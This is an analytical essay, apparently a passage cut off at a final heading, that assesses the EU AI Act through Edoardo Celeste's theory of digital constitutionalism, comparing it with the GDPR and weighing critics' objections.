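# Edoardo Celeste's constitutional reading of the EU AI Act

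## What is digital constitutionalism, and what does the AI Act regulate?

Digital constitutionalism is a school of legal thought whose adherents hold that the principles of modern constitutions, such as the rule of law, due process and the protection of fundamental rights, should restrain the companies that run digital technology as well as governments. Edoardo Celeste has done much to turn the idea into a theory. Dublin City University lists him as associate professor of law, technology and innovation and as a founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network. The network says it grew out of a working group in late 2019 and keeps a public database of documents on internet rights. Celeste's best-known book, *Digital Constitutionalism* (2023, or 2022 according to his university), is about "internet bills of rights", which are declarations, mostly without legal force, in which civil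 society groups and others set out rights for the online world.

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. Celeste developed his theory before the Act existed, mainly with social media and internet charters in mind, and he has discussed the Act in scattered pieces rather than in one long work. Whether the theory fits the Act therefore has to be shown, so this section explains the theory first.

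### Old values, new powers

Celeste's *Constitutionalism in the Digital Age* traces constitutionalism to the early nineteenth century, when its advocates wanted a written fundamental law that would bind rulers. They asked for the rule of law and the separation of powers. Constitutionalism later came to include democracy and fundamental rights, and Celeste now treats these rights as the purpose that limits on power serve. For most of this history, the state held the power that needed limiting, so constitutions focus on how governments may treat citizens and contain very little about what companies may do to users.

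The internet gave people access to information that they can use for their own political empowerment, but it also made them easier to watch and control, according to Diggit Magazine's *Edoardo Celeste on digital constitutionalism*, a short summary of his argument. Private firms often exercise this control. A large platform writes rules for its users, enforces them through code and judges the disputes that follow, yet its leaders are unelected and its users often cannot challenge a decision. States have also gained power over their citizens, and Celeste wants limits on both states and firms. At a French roundtable on his book, published as Celeste, Marketou and Tusseau, *Autour de l'ouvrage d'Edoardo Celeste, « Digital Constitutionalism »*, he said that constitutions contain principles for protecting our physical bodies but offer no clear guidance on protecting a "digital personality".

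Celeste's remedy is a kind of translation, which he calls "generalisation and re-specification", a phrase from the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner. Lawyers take a principle out of the setting in which they first developed it, state it in general form, and then rewrite it for a new setting. In the internet bills of rights that Celeste studied, for example, the protection of personal data is a value in itself and no longer depends on the older right to private life.

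Celeste (2019), in *Digital constitutionalism*, turned this into the definition that he has repeated since. Digital constitutionalism is an "ideology" that aims for a body of norms to protect fundamental rights and keep powers in balance online. He uses "ideology" neutrally, to mean a set of ideals and values, without the Marxist suggestion that the beliefs deceive those who hold them. Kinfe Yilma, who later wrote a book with Celeste, objects to the word. Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, argues that it suggests a settled and coherent creed, whereas the actual initiatives have been sporadic, and that it helps critics who see digital constitutionalism as cover for the policies of technology companies. He prefers "discourse". The disagreement is largely about a label, but it indicates that even a close collaborator sees the theory as unfinished.

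### The values and the process

Celeste's theory relies on a distinction between digital constitutionalism, the set of values, and *constitutionalisation*, the process of putting them into effect. No central authority directs this process. It includes constitutional amendments, court judgments, ordinary statutes that serve a constitutional function without constitutional rank, platforms' terms of service, and the dispute decisions of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. It also includes internet bills of rights. In Italy, for instance, a committee of politicians, academics, journalists and industry representatives, set up by the president of the Chamber of Deputies, drafted a Declaration of Internet Rights.

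In *Digital constitutionalism*, a brief restatement of the theory, Celeste (2024) argues that non-binding texts count as part of digital constitutionalism because people who draft outside official procedures are freer to innovate, and because their demands show where binding law has fallen behind. He calls this lag "constitutional anaemia".

The distinction is useful because it lets an observer hold the values fixed and assess how far a particular law or company has realised them. But Afroditi Marketou, a public lawyer at Université Paris-Est Créteil, argued at the roundtable that the line blurs in the book, because Celeste treats the use of constitutional language as progress in itself. She said that the people who exercise power on the internet do not take these bills of rights into account in their decisions, and that a theory that counts talk as progress can no longer be used to criticise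 the people talking. Her objection seems right about the declarations, but it is much less of a problem for a statute backed by regulators and fines.

Nicolas Suzor, whose doctoral thesis gave the field its name, thinks the times require a new kind of constitutionalism. Celeste disagrees and calls digital constitutionalism an evolution. He grants that limiting private companies is an innovation, but argues that democracy, the rule of law, the separation of powers and human rights remain unchanged, and that the word "digital" only indicates where they now have to apply. He compares constitutionalism to an onion that grows new layers around the same core.

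Whether that is persuasive depends on what the core of constitutionalism includes. If the core is restraining dominant power to protect people's rights, then companies are an obvious next layer. According to Yilma, Róisín Costello, a critic of the whole field, also requires structural constraints on power, binding rules, and clear, non-arbitrary enforcement, and she finds none of these in the companies' own initiatives, only a token reference to fundamental rights. By her criteria, a platform's terms of service are not a layer of constitutionalism, though a binding statute might be.

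### Terzis's objection

Costello's criticism therefore mostly doesn't apply to legislation. Petros Terzis, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, criticises the legislation too. In *Against digital constitutionalism*, Terzis (2024) concedes that the project makes intuitive sense and addresses a problem everyone can see. But he argues that its proponents ignore how digital technology gets made, and so oversimplify hard questions.

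A citizen belongs, at least in principle, to the body that makes the rules. Digital constitutionalists write as if platform users resembled citizens, but Terzis argues that the firms behind cloud services, data centres and operating systems depend on users for data and labour, and offer them a contract that they can accept or refuse but never renegotiate. The public is left to debate the questions that remain, such as which method of content moderation works best or how to opt out of AI training. It never had a say in whether advertising should fund social media, or whether OpenAI could build a proprietary model by monetising the public domain.

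Terzis also has a historical objection, and here he names Celeste, who writes that the digital revolution has brought about a "constitutional moment." The phrase comes from the American scholar Bruce Ackerman, for whom popular movements, not legal elites, create such moments. Terzis also rejects the implication, in talk of a sudden disruption, that public and private power were previously in balance. States and transnational corporations have developed together since the nineteenth century, and by the late twentieth, international lawyers were already struggling, without much success, to hold corporations to human rights standards. He accepts that today's technology giants have some new features, such as the ability to change what everyone's phone does overnight, but denies that this makes their power a separate subject.

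Finally, Terzis argues that law helped to make companies powerful, whereas the usual account is that they grew powerful where law was missing and that new EU acts fill the gap. He points out that the European Commission cleared Google's purchase of the advertising firm DoubleClick, and that EU data protection law acknowledges direct marketing as a legitimate basis for using personal data. He adds that police can use live facial recognition almost indiscriminately "because of the AI Act". This is an overstatement, since the Act forbids police to use it in public places except for a list of purposes, and normally requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use in advance. Still, his general point stands, because a ban with exceptions also defines what is allowed.

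### What Celeste's counter-critique answers

*Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism* (Celeste, 2025), a chapter in *Digital Constitutionalism*, edited by Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Schertel Mendes and Campos (2025), comes closest to a reply, but it never mentions Terzis. The Digital Constitutionalism Network records that Celeste presented the paper at Tilburg University in April 2024, before Terzis's article appeared in July. Celeste was answering earlier critics, some of whom had made complaints that overlap with Terzis's.

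Celeste answers the charge that he imagines a lost golden age by explaining that "equilibrium" means a fit between norms and social problems. Before the digital revolution, the law had an answer to the problems of its day, though not necessarily one that worked in practice. Others had warned that constitutional vocabulary flatters the companies. Celeste agrees that it is partly marketing when companies use it, but says that scholars use it as a "litmus test", whose result may be unflattering. Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on difficult content moderation cases, gets a mixed result because outside international experts sit on it but the company still has control.

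Critics have also called the field confused. Celeste answers that "constitution" has never had a single definition either, though he accepts that supporters should explain better how their ideas relate to older theories. He regards the objection to any constitutionalism beyond the state as an old quarrel on a "new battlefield". He says private rules can serve a constitutional function without becoming constitutions.

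This answers Terzis only in part. The litmus test rebuts the suggestion that scholars endorse whatever they measure, but not the worry that a scale built from rights and procedures makes everything it leaves out look natural. Scholars can use such a test to assess whether a user may appeal against a deleted post, but not whether the service should run on advertising or who should own the data centres. The reply about equilibrium clears Celeste of nostalgia, but if corporations were escaping human rights law decades before the social media platforms, it is doubtful that the older norms could constrain them even on paper. The chapter contains no reply on the part that law played in building corporate power. Marketou pressed the same point at the roundtable, citing contracts, trade secrets, patents and the immunity of online intermediaries, and the published text contains no response from Celeste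 to that either.

Terzis shows only that digital constitutionalism explains less than its supporters suppose, not that its values are wrong. He proposes a programme of historical and economic research in its place, but no rule that a legislature could adopt. Marketou's alternative is more practical. She would rely on specific legal concepts, such as the employment relationship in the EU's directive on platform work or unfair practices in its Digital Markets Act. But these are provisions of ordinary EU legislation, which Celeste's scheme already includes, so her approach is closer to his than it sounds. For the AI Act, it makes sense to use Celeste's values as a yardstick and to keep asking, as Terzis does, what the law leaves unchanged.

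### The AI Act and its neighbours

Not everyone in the field would classify the AI Act as digital constitutionalism. Yilma complains that recent writers present the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, as proof that digital constitutionalism is on the rise, and so mistake the outcome for the means. Celeste's terms can accommodate this objection because they distinguish the process of constitutionalisation from the values that inform it. A statute would be part of the process.

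The Act builds on two older pieces of EU law. The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights. Its protections include dignity, privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and access to a fair trial, and since 2009 it has had the same legal rank as the EU treaties. It binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so it affects companies mainly through legislation and court rulings. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has governed how companies and public bodies use personal data since May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them and requires a legal ground for every use.

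The AI Act is also a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its requirements depend mainly on a system's purpose. A spam filter, for example, is subject to few or none.

Some uses are illegal. As adopted, the Act bans:

- manipulative techniques that cause significant harm
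- the harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predictions that someone will commit a crime, when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits
- the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- the use of biometric data to infer such things as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
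- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, outside the exceptions mentioned above.

Most of the Act's text deals with high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to strict duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including programs that rank job applicants), essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The provider of a listed system can have it excluded from the category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

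Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. Before the system goes on the market, it must also undergo a conformity assessment, which providers carry out themselves for most Annex III uses. Organisations that use the systems have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee them.

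Separate transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, providers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and that other firms build into their own products. Providers must document each model, give those firms the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These rules are the closest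 the Act comes to regulating the production of technology, which is Terzis's concern, but they require disclosure and risk control and do not regulate the ownership of models or the business built on them.

The two main groups who must comply are providers, who develop a system or model or put their name on it for the market, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Importers and distributors have duties too. The Act also applies to a firm outside the EU if it sells into the EU or if people there use its system's output. It does not cover purely personal use, or systems used only for scientific research or only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package whose AI part has been in force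 since July 2026, changed some of the Act's rules and its timetable.

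## Can an ordinary EU law such as the AI Act do constitutional work?

The AI Act is ordinary legislation. The EU's lawmakers can amend it by the usual procedure, as they did in 2026, and the EU's Court of Justice can strike down any part that conflicts with the Charter. But an ordinary law can still do some of a constitution's work, as Celeste and Giovanni De Gregorio argue in *Digital Humanism* (2022), an article about the GDPR. They call the GDPR "para-constitutional", a word they credit to the Italian jurist Giorgio Resta, because it puts constitutional principles into effect without having constitutional rank. Their manuscript doesn't mention the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed a year after they last checked their online sources in March 2020. Their reasoning may still apply to the Act, but that depends on how it works for the GDPR.

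### The argument from the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers generally read it as a ban with exceptions. Celeste and De Gregorio start from a puzzle: why restrict machines that may decide faster and more accurately than people do? Their answer has three steps:

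1. Efficiency cannot explain the restriction, and protecting personal data is not its main purpose either.
2. The restriction and the safeguards around it make sense as expressions of three constitutional values, namely dignity, the rule of law and due process.
3. A law that turns such values into working rules performs a constitutional function, whatever its formal rank.

They support this with the history of the rule. The OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 and the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 responded to computerised data processing, but neither had a rule on automated decisions. In France, a government bill of 1976 would have stopped courts and public bodies from assessing human behaviour solely by automated means. The law that France passed in 1978 barred judges from relying on an automated personality profile at all, and it extended the weaker "solely" rule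 to private bodies. The parliamentary committee behind the change wanted judicial decisions to remain "certainly fallible, but essentially human". In 1995 the EU put a version of the weaker rule into its Data Protection Directive, and Article 22 largely repeats it.

The history shows that the rule was about more than data, but it is weaker evidence of a shared European tradition, since only France had such a rule before the directive. Celeste and De Gregorio reply that the EU took up the French idea because it matched values that other member states already held. The Commission's explanation in 1990 was narrower and sounds more like due process than dignity. It wanted people to be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, and did not want institutions to judge them on their "data shadow" alone.

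Celeste and De Gregorio, though, see dignity as the core of Article 22. They argue partly that programmers build their own values into algorithms, sometimes with discriminatory results, and that a machine can persist in a mistake longer than a person would. This objection should weaken as systems improve. Their deeper claim is that every human being is unique, so reducing a life to machine-readable data treats the person as an object. They recall that the Nazi camps reduced people to serial numbers and that post-war constitutions made dignity central in response. Even if a machine came to understand 99.9 per cent of human nature, they write, Article 22 would protect the remaining 0.1 per cent.

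This relies on another of their claims, that only a human being can fully understand another. But a caseworker with ten minutes for each file understands very little about the applicant. Responsibility seems a better basis, because you can ask a person for reasons and blame them for a bad decision, however little they understood. The French committee had already relied on responsibility when it said that people should not escape the duty of judging one another.

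Article 22(2) is the hard case for the dignity argument because it allows fully automated decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Celeste and De Gregorio themselves ask how a contract can override dignity if the Charter calls it inviolable. They point out that EU law permits proportionate limits on fundamental rights, but accept that this doesn't explain how the law could tolerate treating anyone as an object. Their main reply is that further safeguards preserve dignity by letting the person demand a "re-humanisation" of the decision.

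The reply works, but it changes the claim: a machine may now make the decision, as long as that decision is not final. The reply also protects only people who know they can object and do so.

Those safeguards provide the other two values. Articles 13 and 15 require whoever controls the data to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and explain the logic and likely consequences. Celeste and De Gregorio compare this with the rule of law: just as a ruler must govern by laws fixed in advance, a company must be able to show that it decides by predetermined, non-arbitrary criteria. Article 22(3) provides due process by letting a person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Celeste and De Gregorio admit that a human reviewer costs money and does not in itself remove bias.

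### From the GDPR to the Acts

Since the GDPR, the EU has governed digital matters through a series of large regulations known as "Acts", a trend that Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert named "actification". Celeste (2025), in *Digital Constitutionalism, EU Digital Sovereignty Ambitions*, borrows the term and treats the trend as a more mature phase of the EU's approach to digital rights. He focuses on the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission adopted in December 2022. The Declaration is not binding and phrases only five of its principles as rights. Celeste still calls it "quasi-constitutional" because it links the general values of the Charter to the detailed provisions of the Acts, which gives those provisions a clearer rationale.

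Celeste comments in passing on the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The Declaration says that "People are at the centre of the digital transformation". He could not find this principle in the text of the proposed Act, but he thought it was implicit in key provisions, citing Article 14 on human oversight. He also matched the Declaration's article on informed choices about AI with the Act's transparency duties.

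The adopted Act is more explicit. As Federico Casolari (2024) notes in his chapter of Mezzetti's *Science, Technology and Law*, lawmakers promise "human centric" AI in its first recital and refer to the Declaration in a later one. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties, so these passages are better evidence of lawmakers' aims than of what they achieved.

Celeste's most direct statement about the Act, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a short piece for his university's Brexit Institute, is that it "does not enshrine specific rights for users" and instead places obligations on developers and providers. This describes the Commission's 2021 proposal better than the final law. The proposal contained no individual rights or remedies, but the text that Parliament approved in March 2024 did, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024)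 records. Celeste is still right about the balance between rights and obligations, since only two of the Act's 113 articles, both short, cover the rights of people affected by AI systems.

Neither piece calls the Act para-constitutional or tests it against dignity, the rule of law and due process. The comparison below applies the method of *Digital Humanism* to provisions the article does not discuss, and the conclusions here are not Celeste's.

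### Three values in the text of the Act

The AI Act expresses dignity most clearly in Article 5, which bans certain AI practices. Oreste Pollicino (2025), in *Possiamo affermare che l'AI Act sia parte integrante del digital constitutionalism?*, argues that the bans on manipulation and on sorting people into sensitive biometric categories express the principle that nobody may reduce a person to an object of calculation. Article 5 handles cases where people consent better than the GDPR does, because it has no general exception for contracts or consent. A company therefore cannot make social scoring lawful by getting people to agree to it.

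But several of the bans depend on harm. Manipulation, for instance, is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If using a person as an object is wrong in itself, the amount of harm shouldn't matter. The ban on predicting crime is limited in a different way. It covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so police may still use such a system to support a human assessment based on facts. Article 22 of the GDPR is also limited by the word "solely".

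Outside the banned uses, dignity depends mostly on Article 14. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Andrea Simoncini (2025), in *AI Act e digital constitutionalism*, calls this a weaker version of Article 22. It is weaker for the affected person, because Article 14 does not require a human to decide each case or let an applicant insist that someone look at hers. But it is stronger in two ways. It covers systems that only advise a human decision-maker, which Article 22 generally leaves out. It also requires providers to enable overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. This addresses part of the weakness that Celeste and De Gregorio concede in human review.

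The Act does less for the rule of law, at least from the individual's side, because it restrains arbitrary power mostly by making companies answer to officials. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes, or helps make, decisions about them. That paragraph does not require deployers to explain the system's logic, which the GDPR does require for fully automated decisions. Providers must document how a system works, but they give the documentation to regulators and the instructions to deployers. Simoncini similarly criticises Article 13, on transparency, as a reduced version of a general right to an intelligible explanation.

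Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after a decision has been made about them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of an Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

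Even this right is less certain than it sounds. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. The article doesn't include that word, but a deployer could argue that its staff gave the output little weight. EU or national law can also restrict the right.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator of products on sale. The complaint is about a breach of the Act, not about whether a decision was wrong.

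The Act has no equivalent to the GDPR's right to contest a decision. Pollicino regards the ability to contest decisions as the real test of the law's constitutional character. He supports the Act but warns that people may be unable to challenge automated decisions in court, and that the Act's guarantees could then have no practical effect.

### A refused welfare claim

Suppose the Act's high-risk duties already apply, and a woman claims a disability benefit from an agency that uses an AI system to assess eligibility. Annex III lists this use. The system gives her a low score. A caseworker reads her file, considers the score and refuses the claim.

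Article 22 of the GDPR does not help her, since a human really did weigh the case. Under the AI Act, however, the agency must tell her that it used the system, and the staff who oversee the system must be competent. Article 86 of the Act also lets her ask what part the score played. If the answer is good, she may learn that the system marked her down for gaps in her work record when she was in hospital.

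With this information, she can complain to the market surveillance authority if she suspects a breach of the Act, such as unsuitable training data. The authority can order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it, but it cannot award her the benefit. She has to appeal for that under national welfare law, where the explanation may be her best evidence.

If the system refuses her claim with no caseworker involved, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and the agency needs one of its exceptions, most likely a national law that authorises automated decisions. Article 22(3) spells out the right to contest only for decisions based on contract or consent. When national law authorises the decision, the GDPR requires "suitable measures" to protect the person, and Celeste and De Gregorio treat the right to human intervention and contestation as implicit. Their reading is sensible, but the GDPR is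 less explicit about this right for the decisions a welfare office is most likely to make.

The AI Act does not let her reopen the decision in either version. It gives her reasons, or adds to those the GDPR already provides, but she must look to other law for a remedy.

### Constitutional law or product safety?

Simoncini attributes these gaps to the Act's origins. He writes that it began as industrial and market law for ensuring that technological products are safe, not as a law for protecting rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the Act as building on the EU's system for product health and safety and extending it to fundamental rights.

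In that system, lawmakers set general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the requirements they cover. It assesses its own product or, in some cases, pays an outside body to do so, and regulators check goods on the market. The people the rules protect have no part in the procedure. This is reasonable for a toaster, because engineers can measure the risk of a shock and buyers rarely disagree about what a shock is.

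Rights are different because whether a hiring system discriminates unlawfully depends on context, and often on whether the employer had a good enough justification. Yet Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Casolari observes that public authorities usually make such judgments, and worries that handing them to companies could strengthen the private power the EU wants to control. Simoncini adds that lawmakers left some choices to technical bodies because they could not agree on them. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also finds good reasons to doubt that the Act's regulatory design will protect people effectively.

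This is a serious objection to any claim that the Act secures due process, because due process requires the affected person to be a party. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the Act does constitutional work of some kind. Georgios Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (2026), argues that fundamental rights serve as legal thresholds and trigger procedures within the Act's risk system. The Act's text partly supports this. The test for taking a listed system out of the high-risk category covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and a breach of EU obligations that protect those rights can count as a "serious incident", which the provider must report. The Act also bans social scoring, a ban with no equivalent in ordinary product law.

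Pollicino goes further and treats risk as a new constitutional measure. He places the Act in the latest of three periods in EU internet law. In the first, lawmakers largely left online business alone. In the second, the Court of Justice filled the gap by applying fundamental rights to private companies. In the third, which began with the GDPR, the legislature has taken over from the Court. Simoncini is more ambivalent. He too counts human oversight, transparency and data quality among the Act's essentially constitutional principles, but insists that the Act is a compromise between rights and the market.

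Casolari compares this mixture to a platypus, an image he takes from a Court of Justice adviser who used it for an odd regulation on foreign investment. He counts 105 uses of "fundamental right" or its plural in the Act. But the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national rules for the internal market. Casolari thinks this stretches the article. He finds some support for doing so in a 2022 Court of Justice ruling that the EU must be able to defend its values within its powers, but he still asks how far the article can be stretched before this upsets the division of powers between the EU and its member states. Casolari (2026) returns to the subject in *Of platypuses, autonomy, and values* and warns that constitutionalising digital law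 in this way could make it less effective and less legitimate.

In *The systematics of the European Artificial Intelligence Act*, Ainhoa Lasa López (2024) rejects the constitutional reading altogether and calls digital constitutionalism a myth. She infers from Article 114 that the Act's purpose is to create a single market in AI systems and correct that market's failures, with rights as an accessory. In her view, the Act treats people as consumers who need better information and does not address the economic inequality that makes some of them vulnerable. She draws on Terzis's argument that law helped to create corporate power, and adds that the Charter itself belongs to a legal order built around the market.

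Her point about inequality is a good one. In the welfare case, for example, an explanation is most useful to a claimant who can find a lawyer. But her argument about the Charter would disqualify every EU law, including the GDPR, so we can't learn much from it about the AI Act in particular. A market origin doesn't rule out constitutional work either. The 1995 directive was also an internal-market measure, and Celeste and De Gregorio describe how the protection of rights gradually came to rival, and arguably displace, its economic purpose.

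The Court of Justice gave the Data Protection Directive much of its constitutional role, in cases such as *Google Spain*, in which a man wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about his debts. He could bring his claim because the directive gave individuals rights over their data, including rights to object to its use and to have it erased. The AI Act gives judges much less to build on. Under it, someone harmed by a high-risk AI system can demand an explanation and complain to a regulator.

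## How do the AI Act's risk rules compare with the GDPR's?

The AI Act gives individuals fewer rights than the GDPR partly because the two laws use risk differently. Under the GDPR, people have rights over their data however risky its use is. They can request a copy of their data from a tennis club just as they can from a bank. Risk mainly affects organisations' additional duties. Article 35 requires a data controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller must judge for itself whether a use meets that threshold.

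In the AI Act, risk determines which systems face strict rules. Lawmakers classified uses in advance, so a company selling software that ranks job applicants can't escape the high-risk duties by arguing that its product is harmless. But the protections attached to a class don't apply to uses outside it. Annex III covers life and health insurance but not car insurance. If an insurer's AI system charges drivers from a poor district unfairly high premiums, those drivers have no right to an explanation under Article 86, though they keep their GDPR rights. This contrast fits Celeste's remark that the Act works through obligations on developers rather than rights for users.

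### Judging risk case by case or in advance

The GDPR's risk test is open-ended, so it covers new technologies without an amendment. But a controller that has already paid for a system has a reason to find the risk low, and usually no regulator checks beforehand. The AI Act's classes leave less room for underestimating risk, but they cover only the uses that lawmakers foresaw. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, though only within its eight existing areas.

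In practice the two methods overlap. Like the AI Act, the GDPR sets some risk categories in law. It always requires a DPIA for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National data protection authorities must also publish lists of other processing that needs one. The AI Act leaves some judgement to providers, who can take certain listed systems out of the high-risk category. The category's boundaries also need interpretation, and the Commission issued draft guidelines on them in May 2026, which Baker McKenzie describes in *European Commission publishes draft guidance on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

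Since one system can fall under both laws, Celeste and four colleagues have studied how often a high-risk system also needs a DPIA.

### Matching the national lists to Annex III

In *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, Rintamäki, Golpayegani, Celeste, Dave Lewis and Harshvardhan Pandit examine when the systems in Annex III of the AI Act need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and how far the answer varies between countries. The Digital Constitutionalism Network announced on 1 June 2026 that the study had appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review*. The figures below come from a draft on the project's website and may differ from those in the journal version.

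The researchers collected the conditions that trigger a DPIA from the GDPR itself and from guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit. They added the lists published by the authorities of all 27 EU states and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also apply the GDPR. Where they found no English version, they used the Commission's translation tool.

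They then broke each condition into "key concepts", such as the technology involved, the sensitivity of the data, the vulnerability of the people concerned and the legal effects of a decision. They did the same for the 25 entries in Annex III and looked for matches. When an entry might involve something that triggers a DPIA, they added a separate use case for it. For example, they added a version of school admissions software in which the applicants are minors. This added 36 cases, for a total of 61.

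Twenty-three of the 25 entries explicitly involve personal data. The exceptions are safety systems for critical infrastructure and systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law. Rintamäki and colleagues find that 21 of the 61 cases always require a DPIA, 38 require one under certain conditions and 2 do not.

Probably 21 of the original 25 entries always need a DPIA, since the 36 extra cases are conditional by design and so probably account for nearly all of the 38. The overall figure of a third therefore probably understates how many high-risk uses clearly need one. Pandit and Rintamäki (2025), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, report a similar figure from earlier work, in which 22 of the 25 entries need a DPIA and the other three may.

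Rintamäki and colleagues make a legal error in their matching when they apply the GDPR to police systems, because a separate directive governs most police use of personal data. That directive requires its own impact assessment, so the AI Act still overlaps with data protection law, but through the directive rather than the GDPR.

The national lists range from 15 conditions in Malta and Sweden to 30 in France and Greece and 31 in Poland. Ten of these conditions come from the GDPR and apply everywhere, so the national lists add between 5 and 21. Only Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany and Greece list the use of AI as a condition in itself.

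One broad condition can cover more uses than ten narrow ones, so Rintamäki and colleagues have doubtful grounds for treating a longer list as clearer guidance. The counts also depend on how the researchers group similar conditions. Their draft separates assessing people's "creditability" from assessing their "solvency", for example, and gives the number of distinct conditions as 94, 100 and 106 in different places. More importantly, the lists are not exhaustive, so a Maltese controller must still assess whether a use is likely to create a high risk even if Malta's authority has not listed it.

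### What the fundamental rights assessment adds

The AI Act has an assessment of its own, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 requires it from two groups of deployers:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services such as education or healthcare, when they use an Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure
- any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

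The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers a much narrower group than all deployers of high-risk systems. An ordinary company that uses AI to decide which job applicants to interview doesn't have to do a FRIA, even though hiring software is high-risk, but it will almost certainly have to do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR.

| | DPIA | FRIA |
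| --- | --- | --- |
| When | Before processing that is likely to create a high risk | Before the first use of a system that Article 27 covers |
| Main contents | The processing and its purpose; whether it is necessary and proportionate; risks to rights and freedoms; safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who it may affect; the risks of harm; human oversight; what happens if harm occurs, including complaints |
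| Next step | If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing | The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results |

Under Article 27(4), where a DPIA already meets one of these requirements, the FRIA "shall complement" it. Pandit and Rintamäki point out that the Act doesn't explain how. They propose matching the two assessments item by item, so that a deployer can carry over what it has already written about its purposes, its data and the people affected. The deployer could reuse a finished DPIA or do both assessments together. The Commission's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire with an automated tool, but Pandit and Rintamäki find the tool's purpose unclear. It might only check whether an organisation needs a FRIA, or it might help to carry one out or to notify the authorities.

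Whether a FRIA covers more rights than a DPIA is debatable. Cyber Ireland's *DPIAs Won't Save Us* presents it as wider than a typical DPIA, covering rights such as education, asylum and a fair trial. But Pandit and Rintamäki read "rights and freedoms" in the GDPR as including all fundamental rights, so in principle a DPIA should cover these already. The problem seems to be how DPIAs are done in practice. Their examples of a risk for a DPIA are illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to it and its disappearance, and an organisation that starts from those is likely to end up with a security review. If so, a FRIA is useful mainly because it makes deployers ask about harms they should have considered anyway.

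A DPIA has clearer consequences than a FRIA. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), from the research centre where Pandit and Rintamäki work, raises the question of what a FRIA should lead to and suggests halting the planned use as one possibility. Article 27 doesn't require a halt, or approval from the authority that receives the results. It also doesn't provide for the people affected to take part. The GDPR goes slightly further by requiring controllers to seek those people's views "where appropriate". Both assessments are weak when judged by Celeste's value of due process, because an organisation can complete either without hearing from anyone it may harm.

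The AI Act improves the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in one way. A bank that buys a scoring system often has little idea how it works, which makes the risks hard to assess. When deployers of a high-risk system carry out a DPIA, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires them to use the information that the provider must supply about the system.

### A credit score and a smart meter

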